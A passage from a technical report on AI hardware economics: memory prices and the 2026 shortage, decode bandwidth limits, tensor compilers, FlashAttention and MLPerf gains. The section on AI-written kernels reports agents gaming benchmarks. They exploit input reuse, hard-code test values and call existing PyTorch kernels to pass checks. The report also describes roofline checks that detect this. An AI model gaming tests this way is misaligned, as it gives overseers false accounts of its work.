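The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth has also stopped widening in 16-bit formats. The P100 could perform 29 operations for each byte its memory delivered and the H100 could perform 295, but Rubin can perform 208. In FP4, Rubin can perform about 1,800 operations per byte, but each byte holds four times as many values as in BF16. Rubin can therefore perform about 420 operations per value in BF16 and about 910 in FP8 or FP4. Since 2022, the gap has grown mainly for programs that use short number formats.

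Ma and Patterson report that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, and that the cost per unit of bandwidth rose by the same factor. They attribute the rise to the difficulty of making denser dies and packaging more of them in each stack. Between 2022 and 2025, the cost of ordinary DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 times its starting level per gigabyte and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth. The HBM prices come from a 2024 report by the bank Citi, so the 2025 figures must be forecasts. The rise in HBM prices may also partly reflect higher profit margins due to strong demand. Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run, despite the price surge of 2026.

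Even ordinary DRAM is getting cheaper much more slowly than it once did. In a price list by John McCallum that Ma and Patterson reprint, a 4-kilobyte DRAM board cost $264 in April 1975 and a 3-megabyte board cost $568.50 in May 1986, so the price per kilobyte halved every 1.3 years. At the rate it fell from 2022 to 2025, it would take 3.4 years to halve.

### A language model producing one token at a time

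A language model answers a question in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, so it can use each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt. During decode it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous one. The chip has to read all the model's weights again for each token it produces.

The 70 billion weights of Meta's LLaMA-3 70B occupy 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. One Rubin GPU, reading memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, takes 7.3 milliseconds to read them all. The arithmetic for one token, at two operations per weight, takes 0.035 milliseconds. Decode therefore cannot exceed 137 tokens per second, and ten times the arithmetic speed would not raise that limit. Prefill is limited by arithmetic instead, and at peak speed the same chip would process about 28,000 prompt tokens per second.

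The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip answers many users at once and applies each weight it reads to all of their tokens. But the model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in each conversation, known as the key-value cache, and reads them again at each step. Patel and Singh give its size as

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

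A head is one of the parallel units that relate a new token to earlier ones. LLaMA-3 70B has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of size 128, so a conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up 1.34 gigabytes. Users can share the weights but not their caches. If W is the size of the weights and K that of one cache, a batch of B users produces

tokens per second = B × bandwidth / (W + B × K)

provided that arithmetic does not become the limit first. The table assumes that the chip achieves its full bandwidth.

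| Users in batch | Tokens in each conversation | GB read per step | Tokens/s, total | Tokens/s per user | Share of peak arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 141 | 136 | 136 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 4,096 | 161 | 1,900 | 119 | 7% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 226 | 5,400 | 85 | 20% |
| 100 | 4,096 | 274 | 7,000 | 70 | 26% |
| 1 | 131,072 | 183 | 105 | 105 | 1% |
| 3 | 131,072 | 269 | 210 | 71 | 3% |

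A batch of 100 users produces about 50 times as many tokens per second as a single user's conversation, though each user waits roughly twice as long for each token. Batching greatly lowers the price of a token because it spreads the same hardware cost over more output. The batch can grow to only about 110 users before their caches fill the memory. Even with unlimited memory capacity, output would only approach 14,300 tokens per second, because the chip cannot read caches any faster than that. At that rate, it would use 54% of its peak arithmetic.

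Capacity can therefore limit speed too. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes versions of NVIDIA's next GPU with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory. In this example, cutting Rubin's memory to that size would leave room for 38 users and reduce total output by almost half, even at the same bandwidth.

Model designers have done much to ease these limits. LLaMA-3 70B has 64 query heads that share eight sets of keys and values, which makes each cache one-eighth the size it would be without sharing. Storing the weights in NVFP4 shrinks them to 39 gigabytes and raises the limit for a single user to about 470 tokens per second. Better kernels can avoid some of the remaining memory traffic.

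Other design choices increase demands on memory. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token but must keep all of them in memory. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights per token. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate tokens before the final answer, which lengthens decoding and enlarges the cache.

### The price surge of 2025 and 2026

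Memory prices rose so fast in 2026 that they swamped the trends above. These are contract prices, which manufacturers negotiate with large buyers, together with two broader estimates:

| Product | Date | Price per chip | Price per gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-gigabit DDR4 chip | June 2016 | $2.90 | $0.36 |
| 8-gigabit DDR4 chip | October 2026 | $27.50 | $3.44 |
| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | October 2025 | $8.70 | $0.54 |
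| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | September 2026 | $48 | $3.00 |
| Average of all DRAM | third quarter of 2026 | – | $1.90 |
| HBM4 | forecast for 2027 | – | $3.00–5.50 |

The DDR4 prices come from 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026). The DDR5 prices and the average come from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The HBM4 range is a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At $4 a gigabit, the HBM in one Rubin GPU would cost about $9,200, a sixth of the GPU's estimated price of $55,000.

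The steepest price increases came early in the year. TrendForce first expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, then raised its forecast to 90–95% (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). In the third quarter, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while bits shipped rose by only about 4%, according to TechRadar.

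Demand for HBM started the memory shortage. Rojas cites a Micron executive's estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, each with 576 stacks of HBM4. A thousand racks contain about 21 million gigabytes of HBM. By the Micron estimate, the same factory capacity could have produced 62 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for almost four million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

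Han's *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the shortage had spread to virtually every kind of memory. Cloud companies were also buying ordinary memory for servers that run AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from other DRAM grew even faster. Shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity are also holding back server memory, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

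Buyers have responded by signing multi-year contracts. Price ceilings in these contracts now cover nearly half of the volume purchased, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The ceilings slow the rise in average prices, but the contracts leave less memory for other buyers. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, while industry sources cited by Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Both forecasts could be right if the cuts fall on buyers without long-term contracts.

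### A ceiling or a shortage?

Memory prices have risen too fast for the cause to be that manufacturers have run out of ways to make bits more cheaply. In that case prices would stop falling and might creep upwards with the cost of production, but the price of the same DDR5 chip rose more than fivefold in eleven months. Rising costs would also squeeze profits, yet Samsung reported a record quarterly operating profit of about $80 billion. Nanya, a smaller company that makes older types of DRAM, increased its revenue by 60% in one quarter. A DDR4 chip costs more than nine times as much as one of the same capacity did in 2016, partly because the large manufacturers are moving their factories to newer products.

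The price surge is therefore due to a shortage, but a shortage in 2026 cannot explain why density growth slowed after 2014 or why bandwidth per dollar rose by less than 6% a year up to 2025. Those trends come from the difficulty of shrinking the capacitor, the limited room for wires and the cost of stacking. When the shortage ends, prices should fall a long way, then resume a slow decline. If DDR5 returned to its October 2025 price, buyers would get more than five times as much memory per dollar without any technical progress.

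The timing depends mostly on new factories. Rojas reports that the consultancy Deloitte expects no meaningful new capacity before 2029 or 2030. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's view that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. In China, however, EconoTimes expects that most of the planned new capacity should become available within two years. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts quarterly price rises that shrink from 5–10% to 0–5%, which would together raise prices by between 8% and 31% over the year.

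### Possible successors

High-bandwidth flash comes closest to a direct extension of HBM. The storage company SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined its development. The design stacks flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one stack holds 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and reads data equally fast while using up to twice the power. Flash capacity still doubles every three years.

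But flash takes microseconds to start a read, delivers data in blocks of about four kilobytes and wears out with repeated writing. It suits weights, which stay fixed while a model runs, much better than a cache that changes with every token. It would not make LLaMA-3 70B decode faster either, because four flash stacks would need 21 milliseconds to read the weights, while Rubin's eight HBM stacks need 7.3. Flash is probably best suited to large mixture-of-experts models, which have many weights but use only some of them for each token.

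Another approach, processing-in-memory, moves the arithmetic to the data by putting small processors on the DRAM die. This can deliver five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. Patel and Singh call it the most promising near-term response to the memory wall, as a complement to GPUs. Ma and Patterson disagree for data centres, mainly because of the software it would require. Each processor can reach only a memory bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so a programmer would have to cut the example's 140 gigabytes of weights into more than 2,000 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. Processors on a DRAM die are also slow, and the amount of heat they can give off is tightly limited.

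Ma and Patterson prefer processing-near-memory, which keeps the processor on a separate die near the memory. It offers a smaller gain, two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt, but each processor can access 16 to 32 gigabytes, so at most nine pieces would be needed. Some of the dispute may be about terminology, since many researchers use "processing-in-memory" for both designs.

Three-dimensional stacking places the processor directly above or below the memory. Wires can then connect the two across the whole face of the die, which removes the limit set by its edge. The simplest version adds arithmetic units to the base die at the bottom of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three. Custom designs with denser connections could raise bandwidth too. Heat is the main obstacle, though decode needs so little arithmetic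 that the processor could run at a low clock speed and stay cool. NVIDIA is already customising the base die for a more modest gain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* compares NVIDIA's design with standard HBM4E, the next version of HBM.

The start-ups Cerebras and Groq tried to do without DRAM by filling their chips with SRAM, which stores each bit in several transistors and needs no capacitor. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up far more space per bit than DRAM. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so the 140 gigabytes of weights in the example would fill more than 600 of them. Both companies later had to add external DRAM.

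Switching to diffusion models could also weaken the memory wall. These models produce all the tokens of an answer together and refine them over several steps, so they use each weight many times per read. Ma and Patterson expect this method to increase only the demand for arithmetic, which chipmakers find much easier to supply.

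## Tensor compilers and hand-tuned kernels

A chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth limit how fast a program can run, and software determines how close the program gets to that limit. Better software can bring large gains quickly. On one benchmark, NVIDIA's GPUs produced 2.77 times as many tokens per second as the same GPUs had six months earlier. Once a program reaches the chip's limits, it can only get faster with a different chip, number format or algorithm.

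### From an array operation to machine code

Suppose a Rubin GPU multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers, then applies a simple function, called an activation, to each number in the result. One common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The multiplication needs 1.1 trillion FLOP, which takes 275 microseconds at peak speed.

A tensor compiler first records a program as a graph, in which each node is an operation and each link is an array passed from one operation to the next. In eager mode, which doesn't use a compiler, a framework such as PyTorch starts a separate kernel for each operation as soon as the Python program reaches it.

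The compiler then looks for nodes to fuse into a single kernel. Run separately, the multiplication reads two matrices and writes one, and the activation reads that matrix back and writes another. Each matrix takes up 134 megabytes, so the two kernels move 671 megabytes. A fused kernel applies the activation before the result leaves the chip and moves 403 megabytes, 40% less. But this saves 14 microseconds, about 5% of the running time, because the arithmetic takes much longer than the memory traffic. Fusion helps more when there is little arithmetic. Each further step that handles one number at a time, such as adding a constant, would take another 14 microseconds as a separate kernel and almost no extra time as part of a fused one.

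Tiling saves far more. A kernel that computed every output number separately would fetch a full row and a full column from memory each time. If it computes a T × T tile together, it can use each number it fetches T times. For N × N matrices with two bytes per number, the total is

bytes read = 4N³ / T

| Tile | Data read | Time at 19.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 2.2 TB | 115 ms |
| 128 × 128 | 17.2 GB | 0.90 ms |
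| 256 × 256 | 8.6 GB | 0.45 ms |
| 512 × 512 | 4.3 GB | 0.22 ms |

The arithmetic takes 0.27 milliseconds, so if all the data came from HBM, only the largest of these tiles would keep the chip busy. But the chip has to hold all of a tile's running totals close to its tensor cores. On Blackwell, each processing block has 256 kilobytes of memory for this, which a 256 × 256 tile of 32-bit totals fills exactly. Kernels get around this limit by working on neighbouring tiles at the same time, so several blocks can share data through the chip's cache.

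A matrix's layout is the order in which its numbers are stored in memory. The processor fetches neighbouring numbers together, but a multiplication reads along the rows of one matrix and down the columns of the other. In Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication*, a simple program for an ordinary processor runs about 30% faster if it transposes one of the matrices first. Transposing takes about N² steps, far fewer than the N³ needed for the multiplication.

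Scheduling determines when each step runs and on which part of the chip. A good schedule loads the next tile while the tensor cores multiply the current one, and keeps every processing block busy until the end. If some tiles need more work than others, starting the longest ones first helps. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a 4% to 14% gain from this on NVIDIA's H200 in kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others.

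The last step is code generation. Zadouri and colleagues wrote their kernels in CuTe DSL, an NVIDIA language embedded in Python. Its compiler translates these kernels into PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate instruction language, and a second compiler turns the PTX into machine code for a particular chip.

A kernel's best tile size and number of buffers depend on each other, because a larger tile leaves less room for loading the next one in advance. Four options each for tile height, width, depth and number of buffers give 256 versions of the kernel, and the fastest one can change with the chip or the size of the matrix.

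### What each design automates

Compilers differ mainly in which of these choices they make themselves.

| Design | Year | What the programmer writes | What the software works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halide | 2013 | an algorithm and a separate schedule | code that follows the schedule |
| XLA | 2017 | a graph of array operations | fusion, layout and code |
| TVM | 2018 | array operations, with templates for possible schedules | the fastest schedule, by search |
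| Triton | 2019 | the work for one tile, with the tile sizes | threads, on-chip memory and tensor-core instructions |
| PyTorch's compiler | 2023 | an ordinary PyTorch model | the graph, fusion and Triton kernels |
| TileLang | 2025 | the flow of data between tiles, with optional scheduling | whatever the programmer leaves open |
| cuTile | 2025 | loads, multiplications and stores of tiles | threads, data movement and tensor-core instructions |

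Halide began as a language for image processing. Its main idea was to separate what a program computes from the order in which it does so. A programmer can try a different schedule without changing the algorithm, so a bad schedule slows the program down but doesn't make its results wrong.

TVM automated the search for a schedule. It trains a statistical model to predict how fast a candidate will run, measures the most promising candidates on the chip, and improves the model with the results. Early versions needed a human-written template for each operation, but later ones generated the candidates themselves. Google's XLA relies more on fixed rules and on existing libraries for large matrix multiplications. MLIR, from 2021, is a toolkit for building compilers, used by Triton's developers among others. Its shared parts translate a program in stages from array operations down to instructions.

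Triton requires more work from the programmer than XLA, but much less than CUDA, NVIDIA's standard language for GPU programs, in which programmers write code for individual threads. *TileBench* (2026) compares Triton with NVIDIA's cuTile. Triton users choose tile sizes, calculate memory addresses and can add scheduling hints, while cuTile also handles much of the mapping to threads and memory.

Several other recent languages return control to the programmer. *TileLang* (2025) separates data flow from scheduling, as Halide does, but lets experts set the pipelining and memory layout by hand. CuTe DSL, ThunderKittens and the Triton extension TLX also expose low-level details. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are one reason for this. The developers of FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates kernels for user-defined attention variants, found that users can do little when a compiler misses an optimisation,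 because the compiler hides the details. For Blackwell they turned to the lower-level code of FlashAttention-4, which Zadouri and colleagues measured at 2.1 to 2.7 times the speed of a Triton version.

### Fifty-three thousand times faster

Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, opens an MIT course on software performance with a multiplication that anyone can write in a few lines. A table from MIT follows successive versions of it on one machine, for matrices of 4,096 × 4,096:

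| Version | Running time (s) | Gain over previous version | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, by compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
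| Vector instructions, by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

The last version is 53,000 times as fast as the first and slightly faster than Intel's own library. Such a gain was possible only because the first version, written in Python, ran at less than a hundred-thousandth of the machine's peak speed. The last version reaches 41.7% of the peak, so further improvements of this kind can speed it up by at most a factor of 2.4.

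The C compiler's two steps account for a factor of about six, and the programmer had to find most of the rest. That is typical of ordinary compilers, which have improved slowly. According to Kevin Scott's *On Proebsting's Law*, Todd Proebsting observed in 1998 that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or 3.9% a year. A 2022 blog post, also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, quotes his conclusion that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity.

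Tensor compilers have had more opportunities to speed up programs than C compilers have. A C compiler receives finished loops and must prove that any reordering is safe, whereas a tensor compiler receives the operation itself and can choose the loops. Deep learning chips also change so often that existing programs nearly always use some recent hardware badly.

### FlashAttention on three generations of GPU

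Attention is the clearest example, because programmers have tuned it intensively. For each head, the network multiplies a matrix of queries Q by a matrix of keys K to get a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the rows of a third matrix, V.

With 32,768 tokens and 16 heads, the attention scores take up 34 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A simple program writes them to memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights and reads those back, moving 137 gigabytes in total. The inputs and the final output total only about half a gigabyte. On a Rubin GPU, the memory traffic would take 7.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic would take 2.2 milliseconds.

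FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, fuses all the steps and never writes the scores to memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which the kernel doesn't know until it has processed the last block. It therefore keeps a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ for each row. When a new block of scores s arrives, it updates them with

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) · ℓ_old + Σ e^(s − m_new)

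and rescales the partial output by the same factor, e^(m_old − m_new). The result is the same as before, apart from rounding. Memory traffic falls by a factor of up to N/d, the number of tokens divided by the size of a head, which in this case is 32,768/128 = 256.

After that, the arithmetic units became the limit, and later versions mostly tried to keep them busy. FlashAttention-2 divided the work better and reached 50–73% of the A100's peak in 2023, about twice the speed of the original. On the next chip, the H100, the same program reached only 35%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75% by overlapping the softmax with the multiplications and data movement, and a later version of the paper reports 85%.

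That program doesn't run on Blackwell, because NVIDIA replaced the tensor-core instructions it uses. Translating them would not have been enough to keep the tensor cores busy, because NVIDIA had doubled their speed without doubling the speed of everything around them. Zadouri and colleagues count the cycles needed for a 128 × 128 tile with heads of size 128. The two multiplications take 4 · 128³ operations, or 1,024 cycles at Blackwell's 8,192 operations per cycle. The softmax needs 128² exponentials, which also take 1,024 cycles because the unit that computes them still handles only 16 per cycle. On the H100, the multiplications took twice as long as the exponentials. On Blackwell, a kernel that did one after the other would leave the tensor cores idle half the time.

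FlashAttention-4 overlaps matrix multiplication and softmax more tightly, computes some of the exponentials with polynomials on other arithmetic units, and skips rescaling steps that would change little. It reaches 1,613 TFLOP/s on the B200. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to reach 1,668. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reached 1,787 by fixing the softmax shift in advance, which removes the rescaling, and approximating all the exponentials in 16 bits.

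| Program | GPU | Best 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | about 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | about 350 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3, later version | H100 | 840 | 85% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |
| AVO | B200 | 1,668 | 74% |
| Stashuk and colleagues | B200 | 1,787 | 79% |

Software more than doubled the speed of attention on the H100, but it contributed very little to the gain across chip generations. The best result on the B200 is 7.8 times as fast as the best on the A100. The B200's higher peak throughput accounts for a factor of 7.2, and better utilisation adds the remaining 9%.

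The B200 kernel may be even closer to its limit than 79% suggests. Stashuk and colleagues profiled it at a lower power setting and found the tensor cores busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle cycles would add only 3.7%. The rest of the shortfall is probably due to the clock, which runs below its nominal speed when the chip is at full power. The last gains also raised the error in one of the gradients from about 0.2% to 1.5%, and the approximation behind them fails if the scores go outside a fixed range.

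### MLPerf results on unchanged hardware

A whole model contains many operations besides attention, and most of them have received less attention from programmers. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, makes it possible to compare results on the same hardware from one round to the next. NVIDIA published speeds per GPU for its GB300 system in version 5.1 of the inference benchmark and, six months later, in version 6.0:

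| Model and test | Tokens/s per GPU, v5.1 | Tokens/s per GPU, v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

All requests are available from the start in the offline test, while in the server test they arrive at irregular times and the system has to meet limits on waiting time. NVIDIA attributes the DeepSeek gains to faster kernels, more fusion and dividing requests better among the GPUs.

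The 2.77-fold gain is partly a matter of catching up. Server speed on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 50% of offline speed to 82%, which by itself is a factor of 1.65. Closing the rest of that gap would add only 22%. (Offline speed is not a strict limit. On another model, GPT-OSS-120B, NVIDIA's server result was 5% above its offline one.)

Older and simpler workloads gain less. The cloud company Lambda ran Llama 3.1 8B on B200s with newer versions of NVIDIA's software and beat the best result from the previous MLPerf round by up to 9%. In the next round, held in September 2026, NVIDIA's software improved results by up to another factor of 1.6, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Companies choose which results to advertise, so "up to" figures are a poor guide to the average gain.

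Software can't achieve most of the speedup that still seems possible in inference, because memory bandwidth limits decode. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, so generating 8,064 tokens per second requires roughly 0.6 PFLOP/s, only 4% of the B300's FP4 peak. Serving systems partly get around the bandwidth limit by using the idle arithmetic units to predict several tokens ahead, then checking the predictions together.

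Training is closer to the arithmetic limit. In a separate account of its June 2026 results, NVIDIA reports that training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s went from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU in three months, a gain of 27%. The new speed is about 37% of the chip's 8-bit peak. NVIDIA attributes more than 8% to fusion and to removing the CPU from the control of each step, 5% to faster routing of tokens among the parts of the model, 8% to hiding communication behind arithmetic, and 4% to dividing the layers more evenly. These gains multiply to 27%, which leaves nothing for the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit attention that NVIDIA also lists, so the individual figures must overlap or have slightly different baselines.

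### Kernels written by AI systems

Language models can now do much of this tuning. AVO (Chen et al.) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 the hardware manuals, the source code of FlashAttention-4 and a program that checked each kernel's output and speed. In seven days without human help, the agent tried over 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The last one was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library, though the differences were within measurement noise for shorter inputs without causal masking (the rule that a token may only use earlier ones). The agent took another 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to attention heads that share keys and values.

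The same method produced a gain of up to 4.1 times on GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention. Experts had spent months optimizing attention kernels for Blackwell and presumably far less time on GatedDeltaNet, which left more room for improvement.

Larger claims often depend on a weak baseline. Many studies use KernelBench, a set of 250 GPU programming problems, and compare a model's kernels with PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven models. The best of them, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch in its default setting, which multiplies 32-bit matrices without the tensor cores' faster, less precise mode. With that mode switched on, GPT-5.5's kernels were 0.88 times as fast as PyTorch.

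Averages can mislead as well. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports a mean speedup of 22 times over eager PyTorch on an A100, but a geometric mean of only 2.7, because a few enormous gains dominate the ordinary mean. And fast kernels don't necessarily make a fast model. *FastKernels* (2026) took 384 tasks from real models and found that speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times for individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25 times for the whole model. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Simple arithmetic explains some of the shrinkage. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program speeds up by

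1 / (1 − f + f/s)

A kernel that takes up 24% of the time and becomes 6.6 times faster makes the program only 1.25 times faster.

Some of the results came from exploiting the tests rather than from faster kernels. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), an agent reported gains of over 1,000 times by exploiting the way the test program reused its inputs. The models in *KernelBench-Verified* often wrote code that recognised particular test values instead of doing the calculation. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max scored 84.8% on correctness but only 43.8% on use of the required programming language, because it could pass tests by calling PyTorch's existing kernels. With a better agent, however, a stronger model's kernels in the same study overtook hand-tuned production code on both of the attention operations tested.

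A kernel that runs faster than its roofline limit cannot have done the work, so the limit can be used to detect cheating. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses this check, and also uses each kernel's distance from the limit to decide which kernels to optimize further. Switching to a domain-specific language raised the speed of GPT-5-mini's kernels from 0.40 to 1.27 times PyTorch's, and adding guidance from the hardware limits raised it to 1.56 times.

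The programming language can supply some of the expertise. In *CuTeGen* (2026), a model's first matrix multiplication in CuTe, which has tiles built in, was 4.5 times as fast as its first attempt in plain CUDA. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), advice from human experts raised the average performance score of five models from 1.46 to 1.95. So the agents still lack some of what experts know, at least when they have to come up with the design themselves.

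### The ceiling, and what can move it

For a fixed algorithm, number format and chip, better software can speed up a program by at most a factor of 1/u, where u is its utilisation. A kernel at 50% utilisation can at most double its speed, and one at 79% can speed up by at most 27%. DeepSeek-V3's training ran at 37%, so its limit is a factor of 2.7. Spread over ten years, that speedup would average about 10% a year, while the 16-bit price-performance of NVIDIA's GPUs has grown by 41% a year.

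New chips reopen the gap between peak and achieved performance. Rubin's peak is 2.5 times the B300's in FP4 and 3.9 times in FP8, but HardverFokusz.hu reports that the Rubin system was only 95% faster than the GB300 in its first inference benchmark. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a gain of up to two times in training and expects software to raise it further, which will happen if Rubin follows the same pattern as the H100 and B200.

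Utilisation therefore goes through a series of S-curves, but these cannot add up to an exponential. In the earlier model of a chain, each wave had a ceiling q times as high as the last. For utilisation, q is 1, because every climb ends at or below 100%. Utilisation follows a sawtooth around a roughly constant level, and the long-run growth in speed comes from the chips.

A change of algorithm can get past the ceiling by moving less data or doing less arithmetic. The original FlashAttention moved less data, which turned a memory-bound operation into a compute-bound one. To reduce arithmetic, Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply matrices in blocks with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applying his method recursively five times cuts the multiplications by almost half but requires extra additions. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication*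 reports a speedup of 8 to 30 times for integers and none for floating-point numbers, which neural networks mostly use. Strassen's saving alone would need about 16 levels of recursion to reach a factor of eight, so most of the integer speedup probably comes from the standard integer routine being slow. Changes to the networks themselves and to how developers train them have saved far more computation, but those count as algorithmic progress in model training.

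New number formats raise a chip's peak throughput, giving kernels room to improve again. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reaches 3,159 TFLOP/s on the B300, 40% above the chip's BF16 peak. That is only 23% of its FP4 peak, because the softmax and data movement don't speed up along with the multiplications. For the longest inputs, the B300 was slightly slower than the older GB200 (2,945 against 2,998 TFLOP/s), although its FP4 peak is 1.5 times as high. Lowering precision also can't raise the peak indefinitely, because there are few bits left to remove.

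Wider automation can bring more programs close to the hardware's peak sooner, but it doesn't raise that peak. Kernels that nobody had time to tune may become several times faster, as GatedDeltaNet did. For well-known kernels, the main benefit is getting the speedup earlier. FlashAttention-3 came out about two years after the H100. If a company uses a chip for four years, with attention at 35% of peak for the first two and 85% for the rest, the average is 60%. An agent that found the faster kernel on the first day would raise the average to 85%, so the chip would do 1.4 times as much attention computation over its life. Every later chip generation would benefit as well, but the factor of 1.4 would not compound.

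## Storage capacity and its cost

Around 2000, the hard-drive capacity a dollar could buy doubled every year, faster than any measured trend in AI chips. From 2018 to 2024 it grew by only about 6% a year, mostly because the technology improved more slowly. Over the next two years the retail price of a terabyte more than doubled, mostly because of market conditions.

### What deep learning stores

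The text used to train a language model takes up little space. At four bytes per token, the 25 trillion tokens used for Nemotron 3 Super take up 100 terabytes and fit on three 40-terabyte hard drives. At $16.50 per terabyte, about what Seagate's customers paid on average in mid-2026, 100 terabytes of storage costs $1,650. Image and video datasets can be far larger.

Read speed matters more than capacity when the reads are scattered. A hard drive can read about 280 megabytes per second from one continuous stretch of data, and a 60-day training run on those 25 trillion tokens needs only 19 megabytes per second. But the drive's arm can move to a new location only about 100 times a second, so reading 4,096 tokens at each location would yield 1.6 megabytes per second. Developers therefore shuffle the data in advance and read it in long continuous stretches.

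Checkpoints are saved copies of a training run, which developers use to restart it after a failure. They contain the model's weights and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust those weights, often totaling 14 bytes per weight. At that rate, a checkpoint for a model with 550 billion weights takes up 7.7 terabytes. Writing it would take more than seven hours on one hard drive, or under five minutes on 100 drives in parallel.

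Companies that run models also store the key-value caches of earlier conversations so that they don't have to reprocess a long prompt when a user returns. In the earlier LLaMA-3 70B example, the cache for 131,072 tokens takes up 43 gigabytes. A solid-state drive (SSD) that reads 10 gigabytes per second loads it in 4.3 seconds, while a hard drive takes two and a half minutes. Recomputing it on a Rubin GPU would take at least 4.6 seconds, so a hard drive is too slow for this purpose, whatever its price.

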